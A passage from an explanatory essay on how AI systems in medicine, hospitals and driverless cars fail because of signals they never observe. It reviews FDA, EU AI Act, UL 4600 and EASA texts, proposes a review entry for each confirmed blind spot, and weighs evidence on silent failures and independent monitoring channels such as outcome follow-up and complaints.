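The FDA's main recommendations for AI in medical devices are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its agenda's "B-list" of guidance to publish if it has the resources. Even the final version will be nonbinding, and such advice is easy to put off. For example, the FAA had urged airports to fit transponders to their vehicles, but the fire truck at LaGuardia had none.

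The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs and the equipment that supplies them. If losing an input could stop the device from producing a result, the label should explain the effect. This covers sensor faults but not signals the device was never built to observe. The closest the draft comes to covering those is a recommendation to describe "all known limitations". The consumer heart monitor would arguably have met it, since its label already stated that it did not detect heart attacks. The draft also recommends explaining what the output means and how to use it, which might have been more helpful to the people who took "normal sinus rhythm" as reassurance.

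It is less clear what the FDA can require after release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes a debate about whether the agency needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on the question.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for "high-risk" systems have not taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices. In general, a system already on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Adding a missing sensor could count as such a change, which gives some companies a reason not to add it.

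Four of the Act's articles matter most here:

- Article 9 requires developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks and to test the system before release against thresholds set in advance. It covers only risks that better design or technical information can reasonably reduce, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy.
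- The European Commission's *Article 10* text requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act.
- The instructions for use must cover the system's limitations and any foreseeable circumstances that could create a risk, under the European Commission's *Article 13* text. Specifications for the input data are necessary only "when appropriate".
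- After release, the company must collect data on performance, which can come from the system's users or from "other sources", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 72* text. Independent channels are therefore allowed but not compulsory.

Article 10 comes closest to the desk audit described earlier. A hospital tool might treat a next-of-kin field as evidence that somebody will be at home, and anyone who had to write that assumption down would probably notice the problem. But the article covers the data used for training and testing, and a research dataset could include information about home circumstances, collected in interviews, that the live system will never receive.

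If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the European Union regulation also requires the original developer to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This doesn't apply if the developer has clearly ruled out such a conversion.

For driverless cars, the most relevant standard is UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, with Koopman as lead author. The developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has to cover whether the sensors are adequate for the conditions the car will meet, so an honest developer would have to address the space under the car's floor. But this is one topic among hundreds, and the developer decides how prominent to make it.

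The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and began consulting on more formal guidance in November 2025. The paper has applicants list the operating conditions that matter, give a range for each, and show that their data cover those ranges. If nobody lists a condition, this check will not show that the data lack it. EU law, as amended, also requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. These include Articles 9, 10 and 13 but not the monitoring duty in Article 72.

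| Text | Status | What it covers | Does it cover missing facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Draft, nonbinding | Inputs and the effect of losing them | Only as "known limitations" |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk rules starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Data assumptions and gaps, foreseeable risks | If a gap prevents compliance or creates a foreseeable risk |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Whether sensing is adequate for the stated use | In effect, but without a separate list |
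| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Listed conditions and data coverage | Only if somebody lists them |

A company could therefore follow any of these texts carefully and still have no single page that records a missing fact and what the company has done about it.

### An entry for each missing fact

A deployment review could add that page as a short entry for each blind spot that testing has confirmed. The example below is for the hospital discharge tool and uses invented figures.

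| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact required but not observed | Whether another adult will be with the patient tonight. The tool receives only a next-of-kin field. |
| Conflicting pair | Two people have a concussion, a normal scan and identical records. One lives with a partner and can go home. The other lives alone and should stay. |
| Test results | A nurse asked 200 patients whom the tool would have discharged. 38 would be alone, and senior doctors would have kept 11 of them. With the answer supplied, the tool gave the right advice for both patients in all 60 staged pairs. |
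| Remedy | A nurse asks every patient, and the tool gives no advice until there is an answer. It treats "don't know" as "alone". |
| Person accountable | The head of the emergency department, by name, who can switch the tool off. |
| What reopens the decision | A patient who goes home alone on the tool's advice comes to serious harm; more than 10% of answers in a month are "don't know"; the hospital changes its record system or uses the tool in another department. |

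The test results should include their uncertainty. Eleven patients out of 200 is 5.5%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. If 60 pairs show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The remedy also assumes that patients tell the truth, and someone who badly wants to leave may falsely claim that a friend is coming over. The entry has to name a reopening event that would reveal this, and someone has to be able to observe it. The tool cannot detect that a discharged patient was alone, so the hospital needs another way to find out.

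A change to the inputs should reopen the release decision even if the regulator doesn't require it. The FDA finalized its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service explains that under such a plan, a manufacturer can make changes the FDA has approved in advance without applying again. This makes sense for routine retraining, but a planned update might also drop an input that had been compensating for a missing one.

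### Would the entries become paperwork?

People can fill in forms like this without thinking, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital's results before and after the checklist and had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

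Ontario then required its hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and nearly all reported very high use. Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of these hospitals in 2014. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The checklist may still have helped, since the result was consistent with up to a 20% reduction in the odds of death, but the study suggests that reported compliance is a poor measure of whether a checklist is working.

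A bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. About 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when the company presented it as finished. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, which made the analysis seem like a formality.

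This evidence favors a few entries over many, although none of it concerns entries about missing signals, and a checklist that surgeons read aloud is quite different from a document. Gaps that tests show to be harmless can stay in the audit file. It also makes sense for the accountable person to watch at least one staged test, since a car driving over a dummy is harder to ignore than a written description. If a company has 50 entries and none has ever reopened a decision, someone should check whether anybody is looking for the events that are meant to reopen one.

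### Why a system's own inputs don't reveal its blind spots

Most automated monitoring tracks a system's inputs and outputs. This catches many sensor faults, because a dead camera or a sudden run of blank fields looks unusual. But it can't detect a blind spot, because the two situations in a conflicting pair produce the same input and therefore the same log entry.

Collecting logs for longer doesn't help either. Suppose the controller that has lost its second hazard sensor reads $x_1 = 0$ in half of its decisions and brakes each time. At first, 5% of those cases are really state 01, where it should steer, so 2.5% of all its decisions are wrong. Then the roads change and that share rises to 50%. Now 25% of all its decisions are wrong, but the log still shows $x_1 = 0$ half the time, always followed by braking.

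In general, if $i$ stands for an input,

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_i P(i) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid i).$$

Monitoring the inputs estimates $P(i)$, which did not change in this example. Only $P(\text{wrong} \mid i)$ changed, and measuring that requires knowing what the right action would have been. A second AI model that reads the same log has the same problem.

Inputs that arrive after the decision can sometimes help. A car that runs over something may record a jolt, and a discharged patient who returns to the same hospital creates a new record. But a system can misinterpret these inputs, as the Cruise car did when it mistakenly diagnosed a broken wheel sensor. The inputs may also never arrive, since a patient who goes to a different hospital leaves no trace in the first one's records.

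The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers monitor changes in both a device's inputs and the context of its use, according to MedTech Dive. Monitoring the context is more promising for catching failures caused by unobserved signals, because the context can include facts that never reach the device, such as a hospital starting to send patients home earlier.

### How often does monitoring miss a failure?

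*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures, mostly of AI systems, and found that 19 of them (53%) set off no alert. People discovered these through audits, manual reviews or complaints, typically weeks or months later. Bajaj uses the term *evaluation blindness* for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in place looks the same as when it is working.

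The 53% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general because of how Bajaj chose the incidents. They came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press, and most involved serious harm. Failures that an alert stopped early rarely end up in court, which probably raises the share, but the sample also can't include failures that nobody noticed, which lowers it. These data don't show which effect is larger. Even if the sample were random, 19 out of 36 would be consistent with any true share from about 37% to 68%.

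The share of silent failures also depends on how they are defined. Five of the 36 were failures of the evaluation system itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without them, the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as overloaded servers, was silent. Bajaj labeled all the incidents alone. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of them into the same categories, but did not check whether an alert had gone off.

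Most silent failures in this sample probably did not involve a missing signal. Bajaj calls the blindness *structural* if nothing computed from the available signals could reveal the failure, and *incidental* if a suitable check was possible but nobody had installed it. By Bajaj's account, most of the failures in three of the five categories were incidental. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had the real policy, so comparing the answer with it would have exposed the mistake. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies leave out useful checks than that such checks are impossible.

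Bajaj also proposes a *failure budget*, which for decisions like medical triage would allow one failure per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counting up to three times. Exceeding the budget would be a sensible reason to reopen a review entry. But only observed failures count against the budget. If monitoring misses half of all failures, a system that seems to be just within its budget is at about twice the limit, and one with a serious blind spot may seem to have used none of it.

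### Channels that don't depend on the system

An independent channel can reveal a blind spot because its information doesn't pass through the system's inputs. The four practical channels are outcome follow-up, reference measurements, complaints and reports from people who don't use the system.

#### Following up outcomes

The hospital using the discharge tool could phone patients a few days after they go home to ask how they are and whether anyone was with them on the first night. Suppose it discharges 900 people a month on the tool's advice, and the blind spot seriously harms one in 500. Calling a random tenth of them would give staff about a 17% chance of reaching a harmed patient in a given month, and calling everyone would raise that to about 84%.

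The hospital can avoid most of those calls by targeting the patients most likely to be harmed. If 19% of the patients go home alone and all of the harm falls on them, calling those 171 people also gives an 84% chance of detecting the harm. The hospital should still call some patients at random, because targeted calls will only reveal problems that somebody already suspects. The callers shouldn't know what the tool advised, because it may influence how they judge the outcome.

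Outcomes can also take too long to appear, or depend on what staff did next. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have looked accurate in a follow-up study as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

#### Taking reference measurements

Staff can take reference measurements before any harm occurs. For example, a nurse could visit one patient in 50, check whether they can walk, and compare the result with the note the tool used. Staff should choose these patients at random. If they check only cases where the tool reports low confidence, they will miss those where a missing signal has led to a wrong answer with high confidence.

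For rare conditions, it may be better to install a temporary sensor that only records. Suppose a robotaxi company fits cameras under 20 cars, and each car leaves the curb 30 times a day, for a total of 54,000 departures in 90 days. If an animal is under the car on one departure in 10,000, the cameras should record about five. The company could combine this estimate of how often the danger arises with results from staged trials to calculate the overall risk. The frequency estimate would be rough, since five recorded animals are consistent with a true average of about two to 12.

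#### Collecting complaints

Users sometimes notice a change that monitoring misses. In March 2023 developers began reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4 was behaving differently, although the company had announced no update. According to Bajaj, their forum posts revealed the change after about a week, and no production alert went off.

Complaints are much more useful if the form asks for facts the system didn't have. Companies often can't get those facts later. Babic and colleagues found that 73% of the FDA's reports on AI devices did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Some manufacturers had tried to get more details, but users refused to help or never replied. So the discharge tool's complaint form should ask who was at home as well as what went wrong.

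Complaints are also biased toward problems that people can recognize. A patient with dark skin can't tell when an oximeter reading is too high. MAUDE can't fill this gap, since its reports are incomplete and mostly come from manufacturers.

#### Hearing from people outside the system

People who never chose to use a system may be the first to learn that it has failed. In Austin, the school district had no access to Waymo's data, but cameras on its own buses recorded Waymo cars driving past while the buses were stopped, including after Waymo's software update.

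Most bystanders have no camera or official standing, so a company has to make reporting easy for them. The woman who tried to coax the cat out from under the Waymo car had only a QR code. A phone number in large type on the door might have helped if somebody answered within seconds and could keep the car from moving. A named contact is probably enough for an ambulance crew or another hospital, because they are reporting harm that has already happened. Staff and contractors may also need protection from punishment, as pilots have when they report to NASA.

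Even a good reporting channel is useless if the company trusts the system more than the people reporting. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed money missing from branches when none was. Many branch managers complained that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office treated the software's records as the truth. Bajaj recounts that more than 700 managers were wrongly prosecuted. The cause was faulty software rather than a missing signal, but people who report something a system cannot observe could be disbelieved in the same way. When a report contradicts the log, investigators should first check whether the log could have shown the problem.
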